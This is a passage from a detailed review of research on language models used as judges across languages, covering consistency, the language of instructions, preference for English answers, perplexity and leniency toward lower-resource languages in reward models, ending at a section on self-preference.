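Multilingual training cut the difference between English and Basque from 0.116 to 0.027, but about half of that reduction came from the judge getting worse at English. This may still be worthwhile for someone comparing languages, since unequal errors distort the comparison more than equal ones. The three-language training set was also three times as large, which may explain some of the gain.

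Larger judges were more accurate when they had no special training. In Basque, the correlation was 0.388 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and 0.734 for the 70-billion-parameter version. After training on all three languages, the two were close, at 0.732 and 0.774.

These gains did not carry over well to a second benchmark, which used scores from people. The first benchmark resembled the training data, and GPT-4o had written the replies in it to deserve particular scores. On the second, training made a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in Basque worse in all three languages. Its correlation with the human scores fell from 0.594 to 0.440 in English and from 0.424 to 0.336 in Basque. GPT-5.2, with no extra training, did best on this benchmark, but it too was better in English (0.684) than in Spanish (0.577) or Basque (0.606).

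### Voting between judges and between languages

To reduce inconsistency, Fu and Liu propose an ensemble in which Llama, Qwen and Aya each give a verdict and the majority wins. Compared with the least consistent of the three judges on each task, the ensemble raised kappa by an average of 0.14 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.06 for grades. This baseline represents a researcher who unknowingly picks the worst judge. The ensemble beat its most consistent member in only two of ten comparisons. Qwen alone was about as consistent as the ensemble, with average kappas of 0.27 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.21 for grades, compared with 0.29 and 0.20.

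Taking a majority vote reduces errors when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same Hindi phrases, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and its wrong verdicts look more trustworthy because they are unanimous.

One judge can also judge several translations of the same item and put its verdicts to a vote. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tested this on items that were equally likely to be right or wrong, so guessing scores 50%. (Xiyan Fu is the first author of both studies.) Fu and Lu also propose a "self-evolving judge", which translates an item into several languages and gives a verdict and a reason for each version. If the verdicts don't all agree, the judge gets the verdicts and reasons back and tries again,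 for up to three rounds. The results below are for a small judge, Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Task | Judge alone: accuracy, kappa | Vote across languages: accuracy | Self-evolving judge: accuracy, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 58.6%, 0.40 | 49.0% | 63.4%, 0.45 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 67.0%, 0.22 | 50.4% | 72.9%, 0.39 |
| Translation | 49.0%, 0.26 | 50.2% | 50.4%, 0.32 |
| Story endings | 74.5%, 0.24 | 75.3% | 78.8%, 0.32 |
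| Reading comprehension | 62.5%, 0.20 | 63.7% | 63.9%, 0.22 |
| Exam questions | 56.2%, 0.55 | 57.1% | 60.3%, 0.57 |

A simple vote across languages gained about a point on four tasks, but on the other two it left the judge no better than chance. The same small model had made the translations, so some of the votes may have been based on garbled text. The self-evolving judge did better on every task. Where verdicts had differed between language versions, it changed about 18% of its verdicts, and at least two thirds of those changes were corrections.

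Kappa and accuracy often diverge in these results. The judge was most consistent on exam questions, where it was barely better than guessing. When Qwen re-evaluated its exam verdicts in only one language, accuracy rose to 58.5% while kappa fell to 0.50. When Fu and Lu ran the self-evolving judge past three rounds, its consistency kept rising but its accuracy fell. Value labels usually have no answer key, so nobody would notice when this decline began.

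The most surprising contrast, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks much less consistent than the small Qwen model on cause and effect, is probably not real. Claude was right 85% of the time on that task, with a kappa of 0.18. On story endings, GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29. But if the right verdict is the same in two languages, a judge that errs on 5.4% of items in each can give different verdicts on at most 10.8% of them. With right and wrong answers equally common, kappa would be at least (0.892 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.78, well above the 0.29 given for GPT-4.1.

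So the published figure cannot be an ordinary kappa on the yes-or-no verdicts. Fu and Lu may instead have calculated kappa on whether each verdict was correct. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's labels would then be the same, and its kappa would be low for the same reason as GPT-3.5's above.

### The language of the instructions

A judge's instructions can be in a different language from the reply it grades. HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, has a rubric (a list of grading criteria) for each conversation, and the rubrics are always in English. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) noticed that Spanish replies often scored lower than English replies to the same Spanish prompts. When they translated the rubrics into Spanish, the Spanish replies' average grade rose.

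The replies had not changed, so the increase came from the judge. This was an exploratory check without published figures, and it doesn't show which grades were fairer. The English rubric may have made the judge miss good points in the Spanish replies, or the Spanish rubric may have made it too lenient. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by using only the English part of HealthBench.

The effect of translating the instructions depends on the judge, so translation is not a general fix. Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting four judges in 27 languages, mostly on reference answers. The table shows how much the average score, on a 1-to-5 scale, changed when the instructions were in the answer's language instead of English.

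| Language | Aya 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average, 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Translating the instructions raises Spanish by 2.4 points relative to Yoruba when Aya is the judge, but lowers it by 0.9 points when the smaller Qwen is. A researcher could report opposite differences between the two languages depending on the judge and the prompt.

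Some of this may come from poor translations, since native speakers checked the instructions in only a few languages, apparently not including Yoruba. Gemma's gains are also large partly because it gave oddly low scores with the basic English prompt and more normal ones with most others.

Zubiaga and colleagues favour English instructions. On their first benchmark, judges tested with English instructions did better than judges tested with translated ones. Those also trained with English instructions reached a correlation of 0.73, against 0.56 for judges trained with instructions in the other language. On the second benchmark the advantage mostly disappeared, and the judges trained with English instructions gave too many 1s and 5s.

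Newer models still have the problem. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) had six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the same Korean counselling dialogues using rubrics in Korean or English. Models from different developers agreed less with the Korean rubrics (kappa 0.687) than with the English ones (0.745). Switching the rubric's language changed a model's verdict in 11% of cases when the criterion was a plain positive statement, and in about 15% when it contained a negation, condition or exception.

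One of the Korean criteria was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarized, but it applied the rule in reverse and marked the criterion as violated. Errors like this could be mistaken for a difference between languages in any study that translates its rubric along with the replies. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), for example, used a translated prompt for each of 22 languages, so its scores may reflect the language of the prompt as well as that of the answer.

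Another option is to translate the replies into English and keep the instructions in English. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared this with judging the replies in their original languages. The scores were similar in most languages, but in Zulu the translated replies looked more supportive of limiting rights and more extreme. For labels like warmth, translation could also remove relevant wording, such as Hindi's respectful forms of address.

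Two of these studies give weak evidence on whether related judges misread answers in the same way. Han and Kim found that models from the same developer agreed with each other hardly more than models from different developers. With Korean rubrics, kappa was 0.697 within developers and 0.687 across them, and with English rubrics it was 0.745 for both. But Claude wrote all the test materials, and there were no human labels to check whether the models were right when they agreed.

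In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, the two Qwen judges did resemble each other. Their average scores across the nine prompting methods had a correlation of 0.82, while no other pair of judges exceeded 0.41. The Qwen judges are two sizes of the same model generation, whereas Han and Kim's pairs mostly came from different generations. Sharing a generation may matter more than sharing a developer, although one pair of Qwen models is weak evidence.

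## Choosing between an English answer and one in another language

Fu and Liu's judges read one answer at a time. When a judge instead compares two answers in different languages, a preference for one of the languages can decide the verdict. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a preference and tested whether judges favour English because it is more familiar to them.

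They used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that professional translators put into 14 languages, including French, Chinese, Swahili and Yoruba. For each question they kept the right option and one wrong option, and the judge had to pick the better one, so random guessing would score 50% on average. They dropped questions whose options were bare numbers or formulas, which left 11,478 questions in each language.

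The seven judges included GPT-5.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya-Expanse-32B, versions of Qwen3, and M-Prometheus, a 14-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge text in many languages. The judges were instructed to ignore the language of the answers and reply with only a 1 or a 2.

### Both answers in the same language

In the first test, the question and both answers were in the same language. The judges were consistently more accurate in European languages than in Asian or African ones. The gap between English and other languages was wider in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and other technical subjects.

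These judges must have been worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in some languages, because overrating every Yoruba answer would not produce this pattern. Part of the reason is probably missing knowledge rather than poor judging, since a judge that can't answer an exam question in Yoruba can't mark answers to it either. That explanation doesn't apply to labelling a reply as warm, which doesn't require exam knowledge.

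A judge's accuracy on mathematics in Hindi may be a poor guide to how well it labels values in Hindi. Mathematics answers often depend on a few terms with exact equivalents in other languages, but warmth and caution depend on wording, and answers in philosophy or law can also depend on small differences in meaning.

### One answer in each language

The language of the question and the language of the answers could each affect the judge. To separate them, Zhou, Luo and colleagues started with everything in English, then changed only the question or only the answers. The two effects are differences in accuracy:

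question effect = accuracy (all English) − accuracy (other-language question, English answers)

answer effect = accuracy (all English) − accuracy (English question, other-language answers)

They then put one answer in English and the other in a second language. The question could be in either language, and so could the right answer, which makes four configurations. Here they are for English and Hindi, with invented results:

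| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | Hindi | 90% |
| English | Hindi | English | 76% |
| Hindi | English | Hindi | 88% |
| Hindi | Hindi | English | 78% |

A simple measure of English preference is how often the judge picks the English answer, averaged over the cases where that answer is right and where it is wrong:

English preference = (accuracy when English is right + error rate when English is wrong) / 2

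With English questions, this judge picks the English answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 24% of the time when it is wrong, for an average of 57%. With Hindi questions, the figures are 88% and 22%, for an average of 55%. A judge with no preference would average 50%, so in this example the judge favours English answers to questions in either language.

The real results showed the same pattern. Most of the seven judges preferred English answers, whether those answers were right or wrong, and the language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question.

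Exam questions limit how large this preference can look. A judge that always finds the right answer must score exactly 50%, and one that is right 95% of the time can score at most 55%. A strong judge could therefore look almost neutral on these questions and still favour one language when neither answer is wrong.

In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested this choice with English and Chinese. The test used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the pairs into Chinese, and four judges compared the answers in each pair in both languages. The judges also compared each better answer with its translation, where the right verdict was a tie. They could declare a tie in every comparison.

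| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Prefers English version | Prefers Chinese version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 95.6% |

A judge can be less accurate in a language without being biased against it. All four judges were more accurate in English, but when they did not declare a tie, they chose the Chinese version more often than the English one.

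These results don't refute the English preference that Zhou, Luo and colleagues found, because their judges had to pick a winner and most of the languages they tested have less training text than Chinese. GPT-4.1 Mini may also have tidied up the answers as it translated them. But the contrast suggests that allowing ties removes much of the preference for English when two answers are equally good.

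Yin also reports that 11% to 14% of verdicts changed when a comparison moved from English to Chinese. This is weak evidence of a language effect, because 9% to 15% of the English verdicts changed when only the order of the two answers was swapped. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because random instability would be unlikely to favour English for all four judges.

Models also favor English when they choose sources. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six open-weight models a statement and several documents, and measured how often each model cited the document that supported the statement. They translated only that document and left everything else in English. Llama 3.3 70B cited the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. For Aya 23 8B, a model built for many languages, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 22.4%.

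Ki and colleagues also found that models favour documents in the language of the query. If someone tests a judge only with English questions, a preference for the language of the question could look like a preference for English. The configurations with questions in the other language guard against that mistake.

### Are English answers just more familiar?

Earlier research found that judges tend to favour text with low perplexity, which may also explain why some judges prefer their own writing. Models are trained on far more English than Yoruba, so English answers may have lower perplexity, and this might explain the preference for English.

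A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given what came before. Perplexity summarises those probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every token 1/20, the perplexity is 20.

A correct exam option may have high perplexity only because the model would have phrased the answer differently. Zhou, Luo and colleagues therefore had each judge answer the question without seeing the options. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the right and wrong options in the style of that reply and marked the words that carried the answer. The researchers counted only those words towards the perplexity.

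One question asks what it means to call an action intrinsically permissible. Both rewritten options begin with "the action is". The marked words are "apart from its effects, morally permissible" in one and "only because of its effects, morally permissible" in the other. The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove questions that nobody could answer without seeing the options, such as "Which of the following is true?"

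Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity. The correlations between preference and the difference in perplexity were about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring them gives R², so in a linear fit, perplexity alone would account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

To see whether language adds anything, Zhou, Luo and colleagues fitted two regressions:

preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity)

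preference = a + b × (difference in log perplexity) + a term for the language pair

Preference here is the log probability the judge gave the reply "1" minus the log probability it gave the reply "2". The language term is a constant for each language pair, so all English–Yoruba comparisons share one value and all English–Chinese comparisons share another. If familiarity explained the whole bias and perplexity measured familiarity perfectly, adding the language terms would not increase R².

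The language terms improved the fit. For M-Prometheus, R² increased most for lower-resource languages such as Yoruba and much less for Chinese. This judge would tend to rate a Yoruba answer lower than an English answer that was equally surprising to it. It may understand Yoruba less well, or it may have learned to associate English with good answers, but the regressions can't distinguish these causes.

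The researchers also ran an F-test, which checks whether an increase in R² is larger than chance would produce. With this much data, even a small increase passes. For example, if adding 14 language terms raised R² from 0.14 to 0.15 over 10,000 comparisons, the F-statistic would be about 8.4, well above the 1.7 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The size of the increase in R² is therefore more informative than the test result.

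### Problems with the perplexity test

The test could underestimate the effect of familiarity. GPT-4.1's rewriting adds noise to the perplexity figures, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this could make language look more important than it is. Imperfect controls cause the same problem in Anthropic's study.

Averaging over tokens can also hide differences in total surprise between languages, because models usually split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. Suppose a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 50 in Yoruba, and the average log probability per token is −2 in each. The perplexity is about 7.4 in both languages, but the total surprise is 40 in English and 100 in Yoruba. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports that surprise per token was nearly the same across 23 languages, but total surprise was 2.6 times as high in the language with the most as in the language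 with the least.

A language term could therefore capture unfamiliarity that perplexity misses. However, when that study used total surprise instead of perplexity, language still helped predict the scores of all four models it examined. Those models scored one answer at a time and gave *higher* scores to answers in less familiar languages, so the bias towards English in pairwise comparisons may not carry over to pointwise labels.

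The correlations could also overstate the bias towards familiar text. When a judge has learned the right answer, that answer will have lower perplexity and the judge will correctly prefer it, so some of the link between perplexity and preference comes from good judgement.

Comparing two texts in the same language avoids part of this confusion. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o choose between an answer written by a person and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. They used 200 items in each of 30 languages and showed every pair in both orders. GPT-4o slightly preferred the machine-translated version in languages with plenty of training text, and preferred it much more strongly in lower-resource languages.

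Judges were more likely to choose the machine version when it was easier to predict from an English translation than the human version was, and when a model's internal representation of it was closer to English. These are correlations, but they suggest that familiarity matters even when both texts are in the same language. They also add to the doubts about Anthropic's translation test, because a judge may favour translated Hindi over Hindi written from scratch.

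### What this means for judges from the same family

If familiarity explained the whole effect, a judge would favour text that resembles its own training data. A Claude judge would probably find Claude's Hindi more familiar than another developer's judge would. Its preference for its own model family could therefore vary by language, depending on how much of each language both models had seen.

The perplexity results only partly support this. Familiarity predicts some of the judges' choices but leaves much of the variation unexplained, and language has a separate effect. The test also included no answers written by models related to the judges. Every answer began as an exam option, so the results show how judges respond to familiar text, but not whether a related model's text is familiar enough to affect their choices.

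There is also evidence that unrelated models share language preferences. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) tested 12 models on collections of news articles in two languages. Two articles in each collection contradicted each other, for example by naming different people as a band's original singer. The models nearly always gave one answer without mentioning the other. Swapping the languages of the two articles showed whether language had affected the choice.

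Most of the models tended to ignore the Russian version, and in the longest collections several favoured the Chinese one. Models trained in China and in the West had similar preferences, though the Chinese models' were somewhat stronger. Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain why models ignored the Russian version, because Russian is one of the most common languages on the web. If judges behave in the same way, a judge from another developer could reproduce a language bias instead of exposing it.

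The human preferences collected by Mikhailov and colleagues give a similar result. Averaged over seven languages, pairs of judges from the same family agreed about as much as other pairs, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.29. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a kappa of 0.64. These are close versions of one model, like the two Qwen judges in the study by Mehrabi and colleagues.

The five best judges in that benchmark each came from a different developer (Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic). They agreed with each other (0.46) more than with the human annotators (0.28). Some of this gap reflects a different threshold for ties, since the judges often picked a winner where the annotators saw none. But on 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotators gave a different one. Checking one of these judges against the other four would not have revealed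 a problem in those cases.

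## Identical answers score higher in lower-resource languages

Most judges preferred the English answer when they had to choose between it and an answer in another language. But when judges score one answer at a time, they can favor lower-resource languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026), Ej Zhou and colleagues at the University of Cambridge gave eight judges the same replies in 23 languages. The Hindi, Greek and Hebrew versions tended to score higher than the English, French and Italian ones.

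Other researchers report that judges give lower scores to lower-resource languages, so the direction of the bias is disputed. This matters for Anthropic's study because the Cambridge judges gave identical answers higher scores in Hindi and Arabic, the two languages in which a Claude judge rated Claude warmest.

### Eight judges and 23 languages

The replies came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse reply, and from M-RewardBench, its translation into 22 other languages. The prompts cover chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety, with 100 per category in each language. The researchers based the scores on only the worse reply from each pair because the better replies bunched near the top of the scale, and this choice affects what the results mean.

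Four judges were language models prompted to give a score from 1 to 5: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. The other four were reward models, which are language models trained to score each reply's quality numerically. Developers use those scores to train chatbots.

The table shows nine of the languages. The reward models' scores are standardised, so zero is average. The last column is the average share of chat and safety pairs in which the reward models scored the better reply higher.

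| Language | Prompted judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardised) | Reward models' pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 | 84% |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 | 83% |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 | 80% |
| Arabic | 3.39 | +0.22 | 84% |
| Russian | 3.35 | +0.07 | 90% |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 | 86% |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 | 94% |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 | 89% |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 | 90% |

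The researchers put the shift at about 0.4 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale. Much of that comes from Hindi, and without it the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages is 0.31 points. The ranking of languages also depends on the judge. M-Prometheus, the only judge trained specifically to evaluate in many languages, ranked English fourth and Arabic 20th.

The reward models tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less text on the web. The rank correlation between a language's scores and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, was −0.81. The link was weaker for the prompted judges. "Lower-resource" is relative here, since the researchers class all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, and Hindi as high. Writing systems may also play a part. The reward models' five highest-scoring languages all use non-Latin scripts, but so does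 Chinese, which scored near the bottom.

The prompted judges were given instructions in the language of the reply, so a quirk in the Hindi instructions could have raised their Hindi scores. This could not have affected the reward models' scores, because those models received no instructions.

The researchers also tested two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, on the safety and harder chat prompts. Hindi and Hebrew were among the three highest-scoring languages in all four tests, and English was among the three lowest. The range across languages was 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.71 to 1.28 for Qwen3, which reasoned before answering. The bias isn't limited to the original eight judges, although both newer models are well behind today's best.

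Related judges seem to share more of this bias. Average scores by language from two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, URM and Skywork-LLaMA, had a correlation of 0.59. Correlations between model families were weaker, and some were near zero. But this pair is unusually close, since URM is a further-trained version of a Skywork Llama model, according to *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024). The 0.59 is also uncertain because it is based on only 23 languages, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.81.

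Unrelated judges often scored the same languages highest and lowest, though they disagreed about many of those in between. A second judge from another developer might therefore repeat the bias.

### Good rankings on different scales

Researchers usually validate a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better reply higher. That test can't detect a judge that adds the same amount to every reply in one language.

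One prompt in the safety set asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better reply challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-LLaMA ranked the two correctly in English and Ukrainian, but scored the worse reply −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. If the better reply scored 3 in English and 11 in Ukrainian, both rankings would be correct, but the worse Ukrainian reply would still outscore the better English one.

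The higher scores become a problem when a single cut-off is used across languages, for example to filter out bad replies. In one test, the cut-off was set at the median score for each model and category, so about half of all replies passed. On the safety prompts, Skywork-LLaMA passed 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Its pairwise accuracy differed less between the two languages, at 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

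For the reward models, the average gap between the most and least accepted languages was 20 points on reasoning, 34 on chat, 37 on safety and 43 on harder chat. If each of the 23 languages had its own set of 100 replies, chance alone would produce a gap of about 19 points. The replies were the same in every language, so the chance gap should be smaller.

The researchers say pairwise accuracy was generally above 90%, but only one of the eight judges averaged more than 90% across languages. The main finding still holds, because acceptance differed by up to 34 points even among results with accuracy above 95%.

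The way reward models learn may help to explain how their scales drift apart. Many of them learn from pairs of replies, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A is better = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Adding 8 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so training on pairs in the same language gives a model no direct reason to use the same scale in Ukrainian as in English. This can't be the whole explanation, since judges that were only prompted also had the bias.

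A simple correction is to subtract each language's average score, which is equivalent to setting a separate cut-off for each language. This cut the acceptance gap from 33.4 points to 11.6 on average, but it depends on identifying the language correctly. It also cannot correct for differences in the spread of scores, which was widest in English and narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.

Subtracting each language's average score works here because the replies are the same in every language, so any difference in the averages is an error. Anthropic couldn't do this with Claude's real conversations, because subtracting the Hindi average would remove any warmth Claude actually showed in Hindi along with the judge's bias.

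### Does uncertainty raise the scores?

The Cambridge researchers suspected that a judge gives higher scores when it is less certain what good text looks like. They measured this uncertainty mainly by summing the surprisal of a reply's tokens. Averaged over the four reward models, languages whose replies had higher total surprisal tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

The correlation varied widely across models and categories. When the researchers calculated it separately for each of the 16 combinations, it averaged 0.38 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.86.

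Measures that don't use token probabilities gave similar results. URM scores five qualities of a reply separately, and gave higher scores in languages where those five scores disagreed more (a correlation of 0.73). For the prompted Qwen and Llama judges, the researchers sampled five written judgements of each reply and measured how much their meanings varied. This variation correlated with each language's average score at 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama.

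These are correlations across 23 languages, and languages with little web text differ from English in many other ways. If uncertainty itself raises scores, more surprising replies should score higher within a single language too. They usually did on reasoning prompts. On harder chat prompts, the reward model BTRM-Qwen scored more surprising replies higher in all 23 languages, while URM scored them lower in all 23.

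The researchers conclude that uncertainty cannot fully explain the bias, but their test is less decisive than it looks. Total surprise grows with the length of a reply, so within one language this measure partly reflects length. The two models may differ only in how much they reward long answers.

In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and category, language still helped to predict the score after accounting for surprise. For Skywork-LLaMA on harder chat, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding language raised this to 20.5%. For BTRM-Qwen on reasoning, adding language raised it only from 21.9% to 24.6%.

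The cause of the language effect is unclear. One plausible explanation is that judges detect fewer flaws in languages they handle less well. Every reply was the worse one in its pair, so missing a flaw would usually raise its score. The reward models' lower pairwise accuracy in Hindi fits this explanation, because a constant bonus for all Hindi replies would not have reduced accuracy.

### Do judges mark lower-resource languages up or down?

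In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues write that judges give lower scores to text in lower-resource languages. They cite several studies, but two of them mainly show that judges are less reliable in those languages, which is a different problem.

Fu and Liu measured how often verdicts on correct answers matched across languages. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write replies meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5 and translate them into six languages, and people corrected the translations. Llama 3.1 405B's agreement with the intended scores, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large errors more, was 0.66 in German and French but 0.51 in Telugu. These figures don't show whether the Telugu scores were too high or too low, but when judges in the study gave the wrong score, it tended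 to be too high.

MM-Eval, a test set for judging models, offers better evidence because it includes good and bad texts in 122 languages. The good texts are human-translated reading-comprehension exercises. The bad ones combine a passage, a question and answer choices from different exercises, so they make no sense. Son and colleagues found that judges scored good exercises lower and bad exercises higher in languages with less web text.

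Ordinary mistakes could produce both changes. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of English replies and 80% of Hindi replies, whether they are good or bad:

| Replies in the test | Accepted in English | Accepted in Hindi | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 95% | 80% | harsh on Hindi |
| All bad | 5% | 20% | lenient on Hindi |
| Half good, half bad | 50% | 50% | none |

Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so any mistake by the judge lowered the language's score. The Cambridge study scored only the worse replies, where the judge's mistakes are more likely to raise the score. The same judge could therefore produce both results.

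Son and colleagues give examples of large mistakes by a judge called Prometheus 2. It gave a good exercise about human evolution 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with feedback that included criticism of a nonexistent question on battery life. A nonsensical exercise got 1 in English and 5 in Amharic, with praise for a nonexistent passage about libraries. If a judge can hardly read a text, its score will depend little on the text's quality, and the average scores for good and bad texts will move closer together.

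To measure this, Son and colleagues define a Language Consistency Index:

index = average over languages of (score gap between good and bad texts / largest such gap in any language)

If the gaps in three languages are 4, 3 and 2 points, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. The index was around 0.8 or higher for OpenAI's judges and mostly below 0.6 for open judges and reward models.

The index is a useful measure of how well a judge separates good texts from bad ones in each language, but it can't detect whether the judge scores all texts in one language higher. If a judge gives good texts a 4 and bad texts a 1 in English, but a 5 and a 2 in Hindi, both gaps are 3 and the index is a perfect 1.

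#### Is the scale only compressed?

Scores squeezed towards the middle of the scale would explain MM-Eval's results and some of the Cambridge ones, but probably not all. Aya gave the worse chat replies an average of 4.42 in English and 4.64 in Hindi. Squeezing scores towards 3 would have lowered the Hindi average.

Skywork-LLaMA's results also suggest that it is more lenient toward Ukrainian replies in general, including the better ones. If its scores follow bell curves with the same spread for better and worse replies in both languages, the rise in acceptance from 23% to 67% means that the worse replies' scores rose by about 1.2 standard deviations. The fall in pairwise accuracy from 93% to 87% then means that the gap between better and worse replies shrank by at most about 0.5, so the better replies' scores rose by at least 0.7. This is a rough estimate for one judge and one language.

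The Cambridge researchers could check this directly. They must have scored the better replies to calculate pairwise accuracy, so they could also publish the average scores for those replies by language.

#### Task and text quality

The task changes the size of the bias more than its direction. The prompted judges scored Hindi above English in all four categories, with gaps ranging from 0.32 points on safety to 0.75 on harder chat. There were exceptions among the reward models, such as Skywork-Gemma, which scored English highest on reasoning.

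Translation quality is harder to rule out as a cause. The Cambridge researchers describe M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people, but Son and colleagues describe it as machine-translated. Zhang and colleagues found a bias towards machine-translated text that was strongest in lower-resource languages, so if Son and colleagues are right, this bias could have raised some of the scores. A translator may also improve a bad reply by unintentionally correcting an error. Doddapaneni and colleagues told their annotators to guard against this.

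Only the English text in the Cambridge study was not translated, so its low scores could partly reflect a difference between original and translated text. That difference can't explain why translated French scored lower than translated Hindi, unless the translations differed in quality.

The range of languages probably matters too, since MM-Eval includes languages with far less available text than any in the Cambridge study. A judge may distinguish good replies from bad in Hindi and still score both too high, while its scores in Amharic may be closer to random.

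### The comparison with Anthropic's languages

The Cambridge results slightly resemble Anthropic's. In Anthropic's results, Claude labelled its replies warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. In the Cambridge results, the prompted judges gave Hindi the highest average, the reward models put Hindi and Arabic near the top, and English was last. Judges may give higher scores to answers in Hindi and Arabic, and this may appear as warmth in Anthropic's results, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that.

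The match is weaker for Russian. The prompted judges scored Arabic only 0.04 points above Russian, although the two languages are near opposite ends of Anthropic's axis. Portuguese, Chinese, Indonesian and Dutch all scored below Russian with both kinds of judge. If low scores and rigor had the same cause, Claude should have looked more rigorous in those four languages than in Russian, but Anthropic names Russian and English as the languages in which Claude is most rigorous.

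The mechanism is also a problem, because general leniency could make Claude appear to express more values in Hindi, but not a different balance of values. Anthropic's axis measures the balance between warmth and rigor, and a generally lenient judge marks more values of both kinds as present. If it adds 0.3 labels to each side of an average Hindi reply, the balance doesn't change.

In practice the two sides might not cancel exactly, because the real axis gives some values more weight than others, and a lenient judge can add a label only where it was absent. Suppose 60% of Hindi replies show warmth and 30% show rigor. If the judge wrongly adds each label to 10% of the replies that lack it, the rates rise to 64% and 37%. Warmth's lead over rigor falls from 30 points to 27, so leniency makes Hindi look slightly less warm in this example.

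Leniency about quality might push Hindi even further towards the rigor end, because the values there include accuracy and rigor itself, which are close to what a quality score measures. A judge that overlooks mistakes in Hindi could easily label a careless reply as accurate.

A judge's bias could still have produced Anthropic's result, but only if it affected some values more than others, for example by leading the judge to mistake courtesy for warmth. The Cambridge study doesn't test for this kind of error, because a single quality score can't show which values a judge sees in a reply.

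Anthropic could check its translated conversations for both kinds of bias. If the judge marked more values of every kind in the Hindi versions, that would suggest general leniency. If it marked more warmth but the same amount of rigor, and the translation had not added the warmth, the judge would have a bias that could make Hindi look warmer.

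## Whether a judge favours its own model family

The leniency in the Cambridge study depended on the language of a reply, but a judge can also be lenient towards replies from a particular model. Most research on this concerns self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own replies above what their quality warrants. Fewer studies look at replies from other models in the judge's family. Both kinds of bias are hard to measure because a strong model's replies may really be better.

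### GPT-4 as a judge of GPT-4

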